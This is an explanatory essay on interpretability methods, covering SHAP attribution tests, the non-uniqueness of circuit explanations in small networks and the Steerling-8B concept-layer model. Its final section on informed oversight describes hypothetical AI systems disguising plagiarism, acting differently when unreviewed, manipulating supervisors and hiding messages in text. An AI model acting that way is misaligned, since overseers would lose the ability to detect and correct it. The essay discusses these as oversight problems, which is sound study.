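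In a second test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, then checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activity had changed. Random guessing would rank a changed feature above an unchanged one half the time. SHAP ranked the changed feature higher 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions. GPT-2's output had shifted in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion may change many features by amounts too small to detect individually.

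### Is there one chain to find?

All of this assumes that a reasonably simple chain exists. Méloux and colleagues identify two assumptions behind the search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour. One is that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the behaviour, and the other is that a small part of the network runs that algorithm. In support, they cite pruning studies, which show that networks often keep working after researchers remove many of their connections.

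Even if these assumptions hold, a behaviour may have more than one satisfactory explanation. For example, XOR can mean "at least one input is 1, and they are not both 1", or "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not". Both are correct but have different intermediate conclusions. Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation would meet the usual standards for a good explanation.

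Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, or part of the network. They ran each circuit on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

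They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. A match counts as perfect if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different arrangements.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the extra gates left less spare capacity.

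The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each of these can be joined to the complete earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if the only difference is an extra connection that has no effect, so many of the 85 may be near copies. Running a circuit by itself also shows that it is sufficient for the behaviour, not that it is what the full network relies on. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) is above 0.5, and x is always 0 or 1. Either unit alone would give the right answer, so there are two perfect circuits, but the network actually uses both units. The finding that two different algorithms each matched perfectly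 under intervention is harder to dismiss.

There is still a fact about what the network computed, because its weights and activations determine every step of the arithmetic. But when people try to replace that arithmetic with a shorter explanation, many different explanations pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that choosing the simplest one doesn't solve this problem. An explanation with one more unit than its rival isn't obviously wrong, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

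They suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation reliably predicts what a network will do and how to change it, the existence of a competing explanation may not matter. That is reasonable as long as both explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. If their predictions match only on the inputs used to test them, someone who relies on the wrong explanation could mispredict what the network does on other inputs.

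Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models and that the problem might not carry over to large language models, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should explain why. Evidence from larger models gives little reason to expect a short chain of reasoning. Concepts are spread over many units, and even a heavily pruned attribution graph for a one-word completion can have tens of thousands of connections.

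### Building the steps into the model

Another response is to build interpretable models, which people can understand from the start, instead of trying to explain black boxes after training. Cynthia Rudin made a well-known case in 2019 for doing this when the models are used for high-stakes decisions.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The team works at Guide Labs and includes Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 sanity checks. They argue that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because the explanations depend on properties that training doesn't require. For example, nothing in ordinary training makes hidden activity divide into meaningful parts or specifies what the model should do when an input is missing.

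Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words, so when researchers mask a word to measure its importance, they are giving the model a kind of input it was trained on. This addresses the problem that made removal tests on photographs hard to interpret.

The model also has a layer of named concepts just before its output. The researchers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled the training text with them. The score of each possible output word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder:

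score = Σ (contribution of each concept) + remainder

If "cooking" contributes 1.5 to a word's score, "chemistry" contributes 0.5 and the remainder is 0.2, the score is 2.2. Removing "cooking" from this layer lowers the score to 0.7, as the contributions predict. The SHAP scores of GPT-2's features are not guaranteed to predict the effect of removing a feature in this way.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding the concept layer stayed roughly constant as the models grew. These are the developer's own results, and because the other models had more training, the comparison can't isolate how much the concept layer lowers performance at this size. If the results hold up, they are good evidence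 against the idea that a model must become much weaker to be easier to understand.

The explanations still leave out most of the chain. A list of concept contributions is also a ranking, but of ideas instead of words, and it covers only the last step. It doesn't show how the many layers below detected "cooking". Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the whole model is understandable. A concept's name can also be incomplete. In their example, the part of the model labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make its contribution numerically correct but misleading.

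### What overseers need to know

The difference between a ranking and a chain matters more when people have to supervise a system whose work they can't easily check. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this the problem of informed oversight. Some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. In the paper's example, a system trained to write novels could copy an existing book and disguise the copying with simple rewriting, and even a reader more intelligent than the system might not notice.

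They hoped that more transparent systems would let an overseer evaluate the internal reasons for a decision, not just the decision itself. They reviewed existing methods, including LIME and the input gradients of Baehrens and colleagues, and thought it unclear whether such "black-box methods" would scale to highly capable systems. They gave no detailed argument for this doubt, but one reason for it is that these methods leave out the intermediate steps between the input and the decision.

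Suppose two programming systems receive the same task with the note "a person will review this code". The note activates features for writing clearly in one system and features for avoiding detection in the other. Both produce the same tidy code, and a saliency map highlights the note in both cases. From the map, an overseer learns that the note mattered, but not that the second system might behave differently when nobody will review its work.

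A saliency map could still help when the system should ignore the note, because a strong response to it would be reason enough to investigate. But when a legitimate reason and a worrying one depend on the same words, the overseer needs to know how the system used those words.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that without understanding a model's internal mechanisms, people can't meaningfully predict harmful actions its developers didn't intend, and so struggle to rule them out. He adds that the same opacity makes it hard to find conclusive evidence that the risk is real.

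Finding the internal steps might not be enough either. Taylor and colleagues warned that work on transparency had not yet dealt with systems that could manipulate their supervisors or get around their checks. They discuss Paul Christiano's proposal to train a system to produce a report along with each action, such as a list of the books that a novel borrows from. But nobody knows in advance everything such a report should cover, and one designed to expose plagiarism wouldn't reveal a message hidden in the text.
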